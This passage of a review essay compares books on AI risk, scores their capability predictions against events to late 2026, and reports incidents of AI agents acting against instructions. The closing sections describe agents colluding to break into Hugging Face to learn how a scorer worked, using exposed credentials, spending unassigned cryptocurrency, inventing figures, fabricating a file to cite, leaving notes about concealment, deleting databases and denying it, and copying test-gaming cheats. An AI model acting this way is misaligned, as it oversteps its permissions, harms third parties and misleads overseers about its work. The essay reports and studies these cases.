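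Slate Star Codex retells a smaller example of the same difficulty from Russell's book. A robot concludes that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will convince it. But if it considers everything the value might depend on, down to the minute and the room she is standing in, it can't generalise from anything.

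Even perfect human judgment may not be enough if the machine knows things the person doesn't. Russell helped show this with Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

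| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system, where the code does more harm than good on average, and agree on the new one. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code at worst fails harmlessly. The expected value is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants will sometimes act without asking her, even though she makes no mistakes.

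Letting the assistant tell the user what it knows solves this problem if it can pass on everything, but Garber and colleagues proved that a limited amount of communication can make an assistant defer less. Giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can have the same effect. The limit on communication matters most for a superintelligence, the subject of Russell's book, because it would know a great deal that it could not explain to us in the time available.

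None of this refutes Russell's central idea. A machine that treats our objections as information is still safer than one that treats them as interference. But "provably beneficial", his phrase for the machines he hopes to build, is too strong, because the proofs hold only under assumptions that real people and machines may not meet. Neth also observes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind large language models, obviously corresponds to the calculations in the game. Engineers who accept Russell's principles would still have to work out how to implement them.

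### Christian and the failures of existing systems

Christian, a science writer, approaches the same problem from the opposite direction. Most of *The Alignment Problem* is about existing systems, and he got the stories largely by interviewing the people who built or studied them.

In one story, from 2016, Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, was training a program to play a boat-racing video game. He rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat with a high score would race well. The program found a small harbour where targets kept reappearing, and it got a high score by circling there forever, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race.

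Another is about COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica found in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Christian explains that the problem is partly mathematical, since no imperfect score can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness when groups have different rates of rearrest. It also comes from the data, which record arrests rather than crimes, so the scores partly reflect how the police work.

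In the 1990s Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. It was more accurate than the competing methods. But a colleague had trained a simpler, readable system on the same data, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma were at low risk. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and put these patients straight into intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. Caruana assumed that the network had learned the same rule and advised against using it, because he couldn't tell what else it had learned.

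In each story, someone measured a substitute for what they wanted: points for racing, arrests for crime, and survival under intensive care for survival without it. Christian argues that people who worry about biased software and people who worry about superintelligence are therefore working on the same problem at different scales. His book begins with biased language software and goes on to explain the off-switch game. His argument is a good answer to the complaint that fear of extinction diverts attention from present harms, since a method for finding out what a network has learned would help both groups.

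His cases support only part of the argument for existential risk. They are strong evidence that people often fail to specify what they want and that a system can learn something other than what its makers intended, but they are not evidence that a machine will resist correction. Amodei could stop the boat whenever he liked, and Caruana's network had no goal that depended on whether the hospital used it.

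### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim of any of these authors in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a sentence quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, they apply it to a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky had been pessimistic for years. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fools' Day post announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

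People who hold this view argue mainly that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. A language model consists of billions of numbers. Training starts with random numbers, tests the model on a piece of text, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After a vast amount of repetition, the model can write and reason. Engineers wrote the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but they didn't choose the numbers themselves, and nobody understands most of what they mean.

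Training can reward behaviour, but different inner goals may produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. A taste for sugar helped because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners with no energy. We inherited appetites that had helped our ancestors reproduce, rather than the goal of passing on genes, and once we became clever enough we satisfied those appetites directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally odd appetites left over from training. They argue that keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them, and that people might interfere, so the machine would have reasons to get rid of us.

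The analogy with evolution is a good argument that nobody can set a model's goals precisely, but a weaker one that those goals will be lethal. Engineers watch what they are training and can try again, which evolution could not do. Humans have also continued to care about their children, even though they have invented artificial sweeteners. The analogy doesn't show how far a machine's goals can drift from its makers' intentions before people die.

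#### The missing leap

Reviewers complained most about Yudkowsky and Soares' account of how machines would become superintelligent. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* objects that they insist AI will become all-powerful without discussing how computers might get there. Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, is more damaging because she shares many of their concerns. MIRI's older argument relied on an intelligence explosion, in which one machine would very quickly surpass humanity. She found that the book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it, though she thinks the later chapters depend on it.

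She is responding to their claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She argues that if AI improves gradually, people can study each system and learn from failures that don't kill them, and that only a sudden leap would make today's systems useless as practice. Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of her review by saying that his arguments do not depend on a fast leap, but she disagreed.

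*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a longer defence by another safety researcher, backs Yudkowsky. In the book's fictional takeover, the AI can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. The defence compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect late. Earlier space missions would teach us a lot about deflecting it, but we would still have only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. In a comment on the defence, Collier accepted that she had carelessly treated several kinds of fast progress as the same thing. She still held that the story makes sense only if the first dangerous AI differs radically from the ones before it.

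There can be only one first attempt at controlling a machine that could defeat us, however slowly it arrives. But gradual progress should make that attempt easier, because the machine just before it would be nearly as capable and people could have tested it thoroughly. The exception is the treacherous turn, which would make the last safe machine a poor guide to the first dangerous one, even if the two were almost equally intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires a sudden change in behaviour, but not in intelligence. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic has since made rapid progress more plausible, though it does not settle this question.

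Collier also objected to the book's picture of one dominant machine. The defence quotes the book's answer that thousands of superhuman machines could be waiting for a day when a change of strategy would succeed. That shows that several machines could be as dangerous as one, but not that they would cooperate with one another instead of with us.

#### How alien are they?

Collier doubts that growing AI, rather than writing it by hand, makes its goals alien. She points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected engineers to write AI by hand and reached the same conclusion about its values, so the conclusion can't rest on how AI is made. Training might even make AI's goals less alien, since today's models learn from human writing. One of the book's examples is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Collier responds that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend,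 which is easy to understand, and that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a conclusion can have more than one argument for it, and that a chatbot's good behavior is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. But Collier thinks they use current systems as evidence when those systems misbehave and call them irrelevant when someone fixes the problem. That complaint is fair, because if Sydney counts as evidence that training produces strange goals, its better-behaved successors should count as evidence too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) likewise say that one would expect a book with such a title to be full of evidence.

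They have a stake in the answer because critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but their demand for evidence is still reasonable.

#### Certainty and the proposed halt

Even sympathetic readers objected to the book's confidence. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that one reviewer, Buck, called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but thought the book ignored critical counterarguments, mostly about how the world might change before superintelligence arrives.

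The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records part of the argument that followed. A defender said that nobody could be more than 90 per cent sure that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue for a 10 per cent chance. He is right, and a reader who puts the chance at 10 per cent disagrees with the claim in their title.

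The difference in confidence affects the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. At about $30,000 each, eight chips would cost about $240,000. That is far more than a household would spend, but companies were using tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model in 2025. Collier thinks the policy is impossible to carry out and would wreck the world economy. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that people could keep using the AI they already have, so they would lose future gains but not present income.

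That reply understates the disruption to companies that have invested in anticipation of those gains, but it rightly distinguishes forgoing growth from becoming poorer. Enforcement is the harder problem, since a halt fails if one government cheats. If extinction is nearly certain without a halt, even a poor chance of enforcing one may be worth the economic cost. If the probability of extinction is 10 per cent, a reader has to ask how much of the risk a halt would remove compared with less drastic measures, such as Russell's research programme or slower development under supervision.

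## How the books' claims about AI's abilities have held up

The authors first disagree about how far off human-level AI is. Nobody can settle that yet, but the books published from 2015 to 2021 also make many smaller claims about what machines could do or would soon do, and as of December 2026 most of those are easy to check.

The books both described what AI could do at the time and predicted what it would be able to do later. For example, Marcus and Davis correctly wrote in 2019 that no program could reliably answer questions about a children's story, and they predicted that deep learning would not solve the problem. The table scores only predictions, because a description that was accurate when written doesn't become wrong when AI improves. It includes one later claim by Russell because he is worried about existential risk but doubted AI's abilities.

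| Claim | Author | What a machine would have to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that learn only from online data are extremely unlikely to match people at reading | Mitchell, 2019 | Match people on Winograd schemas, where the best score in the book was 61 per cent | Done by 2021, though Mitchell denies that the scores show understanding |
| Deep learning will not teach machines to read | Marcus and Davis, 2019 | Work out things that an unfamiliar story leaves unsaid | Failed |
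| Nobody is near human-level translation | Wooldridge, 2020 | Translate as well as a good professional | Mostly failed for widely spoken languages |
| Nobody is near a machine that writes interesting stories | Wooldridge, 2020 | Write stories that people want to read | Failed for short pieces, disputed for novels |
| Good live translation of speech will arrive within a decade | Wooldridge, 2020 | Translate a conversation as it happens | On sale since 2025 |
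| Driverless cars are a realistic prospect | Wooldridge, 2020 | Carry passengers with nobody at the wheel | Correct |
| Cars that can drive anywhere are not imminent | Mitchell, 2019 | Drive wherever a person can | Correct so far |
| No known method leads from narrow AI to general intelligence | Larson, 2021 | Find explanations and arguments nobody supplied, in many fields | Weaker, but open |
| General intelligence is many decades away, if not centuries | Mitchell, 2019 | Do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do | Open |
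| A machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and the singularity will come by 2045 | Kurzweil | Pass as human under demanding questions; later, multiply human intelligence millions of times | Neither date has arrived |
| Superintelligence will come within his children's lifetime | Russell, 2019 | Far outperform the best humans in nearly every field | Open |
| Language models may have almost reached a plateau | Russell, 2025 | Keep improving | Failed within a year |

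### Winograd schemas after 2019

The 61 per cent figure that Warne copied from Mitchell's book was out of date before the book appeared. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, report that in 2018 programs built on one of the new language models did no better than always choosing the most common answer. In May 2019 a team including Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1 per cent on the same set. People get about 95 per cent.

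Mitchell herself reported later results in Quanta Magazine. GPT-3 scored nearly 90 per cent in 2020, and by December 2021 the best models scored about 97 per cent on another set, roughly as well as people.

Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences allow a shortcut like the one in the racecar example. A program that used shortcuts to get all 37 right and guessed at random on the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57 per cent. These known shortcuts can't explain a score of 90 per cent, though subtler ones may explain part of it. When another group tightened the marking and corrected for leaks from the training data, the models' scores fell significantly.

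A team at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to close the loopholes with WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 sentences from which they had removed any that a simpler program solved too easily. Language models did much worse on it at first, but by late 2021 larger ones scored close to 90 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. Mitchell was still unconvinced, because the filtering had separated some sentences from their twins, and when models had to get both twins right, they did much worse than people.

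In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis, predicting that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan more or less did. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that these doubters were right and that solving the puzzles is no substitute for common sense.

Hofstadter raised his objection eight years before the scores rose, so it was not an excuse made after the fact. But he expected engineers to invent tricks for one narrow kind of puzzle, and GPT-3 was a general text predictor, not designed to work out what pronouns refer to. Its score is therefore better evidence of broad ability than the same score from a purpose-built program would be.

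Writers kept using ambiguous pronouns to illustrate what machines lacked. In November 2021, Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* introduced a talk by Larson with a sentence in which "they" could mean either the audience or computers, and pointed out that readers would immediately know which was meant. By then, the best language models could interpret such pronouns about as well as readers could.

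### Almanzo's wallet

Marcus and Davis chose a harder test in *Rebooting AI* (2019). The chapter "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?" quotes a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy* in which a boy, Almanzo, asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost a wallet. Mr Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket, shouts that he has, and counts the money twice when he gets the wallet back. A reader has to infer why he slapped his pocket and whether he knew the wallet was missing before Almanzo spoke. That requires knowing that people keep wallets in pockets, can drop things without noticing, and check urgently when they think they have lost something valuable.

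In November 2018 Marcus and Davis put four simpler questions about the scene to a leading program. It got two right, but answered that Mr Thompson had found the wallet. They called computers "functionally illiterate" and did not expect deep learning to change that. In their view, deep learning connected an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat", but had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts or to bring in background knowledge. They also argued that nobody had a big enough collection of questions and answers to train it on.

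Chatbots now routinely answer questions like these. The original questions about the wallet are no longer a fair test, because they have been in print since 2019 and may well be in the training data. But Marcus and Davis also suggested asking what would have happened if Mr Thompson had felt a bulge where he expected his wallet, and wrote that you couldn't even put that question to a deep learning system. People now write new stories and ask such systems odder questions about them.

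Ordinary text turned out to supply the training that Marcus and Davis thought was missing. A model that predicts the next line of the scene well has probably learned something about wallets and pockets. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who argued in 2023 that a network learning to predict text is learning "a world model". She doubts this, and thinks any such model is unlike a human's.

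The chapter's examples of translation errors include a French sentence about eating an avocado, which Google Translate turned into "I eat a lawyer for lunch" because *avocat* means both and people write more about lawyers. Current language models get this right. In August 2018 Google Translate also chose the wrong French verb for an electrician who "works on Sundays", as though he were a machine in working order. By March 2019 it translated that sentence correctly, but the error returned if someone left off the full stop or changed the electrician to an engineer. Sceptics still complain that a system can pass one example and fail another almost identical to it, and they have more recent evidence for this.

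### Wooldridge's ranking

Wooldridge's 2020 history ranks tasks by how close AI was to solving them. He counts arithmetic, chess and Go among the solved tasks, and says researchers were making real progress on driverless cars and automatic captions for pictures. He thought nobody was close to solving six others: understanding a story and answering questions about it, translating as well as a person, interpreting what is going on in a photograph, writing interesting stories, interpreting a work of art, and reaching human-level general intelligence.

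Ordinary chatbots now do the first and third of these. They translate between widely spoken languages well enough that many professional translators start from a machine's draft, though people still carefully revise legal and literary work. Stories and art are harder to judge because what counts as interesting is a matter of taste. Mitchell, who is hard to impress, mentions imitations of famous authors, prizewinning pictures and chart-topping songs. General intelligence is the only goal that is clearly still open.

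Wooldridge also got the order wrong. He put driverless cars ahead of understanding stories, but by the end of 2022 anyone with a web browser could question a chatbot about a story, while very few people had ridden in a driverless car.

He did better when he said what would happen. In the book's introduction, which Macmillan has put online, he expected good live translation of speech within a decade, and in 2025 Apple began selling earphones that translate speech live. He also called driverless cars "a realistic prospect". Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles found that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

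Mitchell was also right to doubt that cars able to drive anywhere were imminent. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Most human drivers would know at once what a row of police cars across the road meant. The sceptics of 2019 had this kind of mistake in mind, and the cars still make it, even though they drive more safely than people on average.

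In *From the Golden Age to... Roombas*, Wooldridge describes the ultimate dream of AI as a machine that can read a book, write one, understand a joke, make an omelette, ride a bicycle and tie its shoelaces. Machines have advanced fastest on the first three. One likely reason is that people have written an enormous amount about books and jokes but learn to tie shoelaces mostly by practice.

In *The road to conscious machines*, a review of Wooldridge's book, Krzanowski (2021) takes the book's message to be that general intelligence is possible but not close, and that researchers are not on the right track. Krzanowski observes that a person doesn't need millions of examples to learn to recognise a cat. Neural networks still learn far less efficiently than children, who hear only a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model trains on. But companies had enough text and computing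 power to make up for this, and the approach researchers were already using led to systems that can do most of the tasks at the far end of Wooldridge's list.

### Kurzweil's dates and Russell's plateau

Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test is three years away and now looks fairly conservative. His judgment of particular products has been less reliable. In 2018 he announced Google Talk to Books, which was supposed to use language understanding to search 100,000 books. When Marcus and Davis asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of its 20 answers correctly named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. Marcus and Davis were right about Talk to Books in 2018, but Kurzweil seems to have been closer to right about the next ten years.

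Russell, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than most, made a mistake very similar to the sceptics'. In late 2025 he told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that he doubted language models would lead to AGI. "We may have reached pretty much the plateau," he said, arguing that companies had used up all the high-quality text. He had marked students' papers the previous evening and thought two were AI-written "word salad". He gave the AI bubble a 75 per cent chance of bursting, and hoped for a decade of respite.

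Evidence from 2026 contradicts him on the plateau. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If a shortage of text were stopping progress, it should have shown up in this loss.

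Russell could still be right that language models won't become AGI without some further discovery. Whitworth also reports that Russell expects AGI eventually, whatever happens to the bubble, and regards it as an existential threat. His worry never depended on a high opinion of chatbots, so their progress doesn't much change his argument, except that it leaves less time for the research he wants.

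### Jagged intelligence and the open problems

Mitchell now accepts that AI systems do many things extremely well. Her June 2026 essay is about how uneven their abilities are, which people in the field call jagged intelligence. A person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can nearly always solve easy ones, but she argues that we can't infer a machine's abilities this way.

Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A system that has learned to do something with every number in a problem may subtract five and get 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially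 worse on problems like this than on the originals. Sutskever, despite his faith in prediction, said in 2025 that such models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

She gives several reasons to distrust high scores on the standard tests, which researchers call benchmarks:

- A model may have seen the answers. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.
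- It may be right for a bad reason. A network that sorted photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones.
- A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. The bar exam assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet.

Mitchell adds that a job is more than a set of tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026 Dario Amodei said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. The 12 months end in a few weeks, and the forecast will probably prove wrong, since OpenAI's agents recently failed three-quarters of the time at one kind of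 complex programming.

These are good reasons to be careful with benchmarks, but famous open problems are a different kind of test. No model could have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Shortcuts don't help either, because a proof is correct only if every step follows, and a computer can check the steps. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, and computers calculate the determinant easily. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows at a manageable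 (polynomial) rate with the size of the grid.

Mathematicians also proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI that month. In 2014 Davis had used this problem as an example of a goal for which a superintelligence might take over the resources of the galaxy, but the proof required far fewer resources.

The results are too numerous to be flukes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

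This is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems only match patterns in their training data. It also weakens Larson's claim, because finding a long proof takes good guesses. Larson could fairly reply that mathematics has fixed rules, which makes it more like Go than like Manhattan. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

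The mathematical results answer Mitchell's doubts about memorised answers and lucky shortcuts, but not her point about jobs, and they make AI's abilities look more jagged than ever. A jagged machine could still do great harm if it were good enough at the particular things the harm required, even if it made simple counting mistakes. Jaggedness also makes a machine harder to test, because we can infer little from its failures in one area about what it can do in another.

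### Current forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047.

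Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects "Minimal AGI" much sooner. By this he means roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate.

The two forecasts are about 20 years apart, but part of that gap comes from their different standards. A machine could meet Legg's standard and still be worse than a good barrister or surgeon's adviser, while the panel's standard requires it to outperform nearly everyone in every such occupation. If machines fell short in even one profession until 2050, the panel's standard would not be met before then. The panel also answered before most of the year's mathematical results. Still, some of the gap is probably real disagreement about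 how soon machines will cope with messy, open-ended work, and Mitchell's doubts are also about this kind of work.

The panel's dates fall in the same range as those in the 2016 and 2018 surveys Mitchell cited, whose median answers for human-level AI ran from 2040 to 2060. The questions were different, so the similar dates don't prove that experts learned nothing in between. But the panel's median forecast is now earlier than "many decades, if not centuries", even though the group is fairly cautious and was asked about a demanding version of the milestone.

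### Which verdicts rested on the failed claims

Suppose an author thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will build superhuman machines this century, and a 60 per cent chance for each of the other four steps in the argument for existential risk. Those four steps together have a 13 per cent chance, so the whole argument has a 1.3 per cent chance. If the events of 2026 persuade this author that superhuman machines are 80 per cent likely, the result rises to about 10 per cent. An author who already thought such machines nearly certain has little to revise. So does an author who is sure that machines will never pursue goals against our wishes, because a later step is then close to zero, which keeps the result close to zero whatever the chance of the first.

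Marcus and Davis have the most to revise. In a passage quoted in *Should we be worried about the prospect of AI superintelligence*, they pointed out that robots struggled with doorknobs and that Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. They compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have been more useful. They judged the risk directly from AI's weak abilities, as did Etzioni when he joked about machines that couldn't work out what "it" referred to. Readers who found either view reassuring in 2019 have since lost most of their reason to.

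Mitchell's forecast that general intelligence was very distant has lost support too, but she also argues that a machine's goals would develop along with its common sense. Winograd scores and proofs don't test that second argument. Larson's case is closer to Marcus and Davis's because it is mostly about ability. Wooldridge falls somewhere in between, since he relied partly on the slow progress of software, which has since sped up, and partly on his view that the takeover scenario itself was implausible.

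The record of AI's abilities has little bearing on the arguments of Domingos, Hawkins, or Zador and LeCun, who held that even a brilliant machine would have no wish to harm us. Domingos and Hawkins also expected great progress within decades. The record also doesn't weaken the case of the writers who care most about present harms, since advances elsewhere in AI, such as proving theorems, don't make a wrongful arrest any less wrongful.

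AI's progress vindicates the worried authors only on the first step of their argument, that AI would become more capable. Even if all of Kurzweil's dates prove right, Bostrom could still be wrong about what goals machines will have.

One sceptical argument has weakened for a different reason. Long (2019), who interviewed Davis for AI Impacts, wrote that Davis doubted the risks were "substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work". The doubt about tractability made more sense in 2019 than it does now, when safety researchers can run experiments on very capable systems. If Russell is right that AGI will need a different design, some of that work will be wasted, but researchers are no longer limited to studying hypothetical machines.

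## Whether AI systems act against instructions without malice

Domingos, Hawkins and others thought a machine without desires of its own would not turn on people, while Bostrom and Russell thought an ordinary goal could be enough to make it do harm. When most of their books appeared, both sides had to rely on thought experiments and game-playing programs. Since 2025, companies and researchers have reported many cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things people had told them not to do. The main evidence about motive is the reasoning the agents write down while working out their next step.

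### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and instructions to obtain a secret string, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

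Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the trouble usually began with an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, nobody can get the flag through the specified flaw. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to get the flags another way. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected an automatic scorer to check their method as well as their answer. They set out to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

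The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Most had several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
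| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain login details or shared computing resources | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

None of these motives is hostility. The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Marcus and Davis had hoped that a machine able to understand harm could follow a general rule against it, but these agents could state the rule and still break it.

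Some agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to get information for the others. In this respect they differed from Omohundro's chess robot, which has a reason to stay switched on. Most of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". This fits the argument about self-preservation, since an agent that can no longer reach its goal has no reason to keep running. But the agents had also adopted a goal from one another that nobody at OpenAI had given them.

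OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to training. During an earlier training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI compares it to the racing boat that circled for points, which Christian describes in *The Alignment Problem*. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

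Scoring can favour cheating when a task is impossible. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and giving up earns nothing. Honest work on an impossible task also earns nothing, so a cheat with even a 1 per cent chance of success has a higher expected score. If an honest report that the task is broken earned half a point, a cheat would have to work more than half the time to be worth trying. OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

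### Other incidents

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The table describes two of these and four from an earlier batch, which Forlini reported in September (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

| Task or setting | What the system did | Motive, where reported |
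|---|---|---|
| A research task | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it | Finishing the task; it questioned whether this was "ethical" |
| A task during testing | Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it | Finishing the task; it called the money "effectively abandoned" |
| A question about earnings in a Californian county | Used exposed login details without permission, found no figures and invented some | None reported |
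| A question whose answer needed a web source | Solved it by calculation, then uploaded a file so that it could cite it | Satisfying the request for a citation |
| Training of GPT-5.6 Sol | Left notes for itself such as "Be transparent only if asked" | Concealing mistakes or misbehaviour |
| Training of an unreleased version of Astra, a later model | Left notes, 27 times, telling itself to feel "no obligation to be subservient" | None reported |

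AI systems already on sale have also done damage. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a Replit coding agent erased a live database in 2025 and then denied it. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the deletions to the model misinterpreting instructions and permissions, which requires no motive.

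These cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides which ones to publish and nobody outside the company knows how many uneventful runs there were for each.

### An experiment on cheating

Researchers can rerun an experiment with one thing changed, which nobody can do with the Hugging Face attack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, and told agents that couldn't finish to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code just to satisfy it.

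When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

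The cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of the time when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

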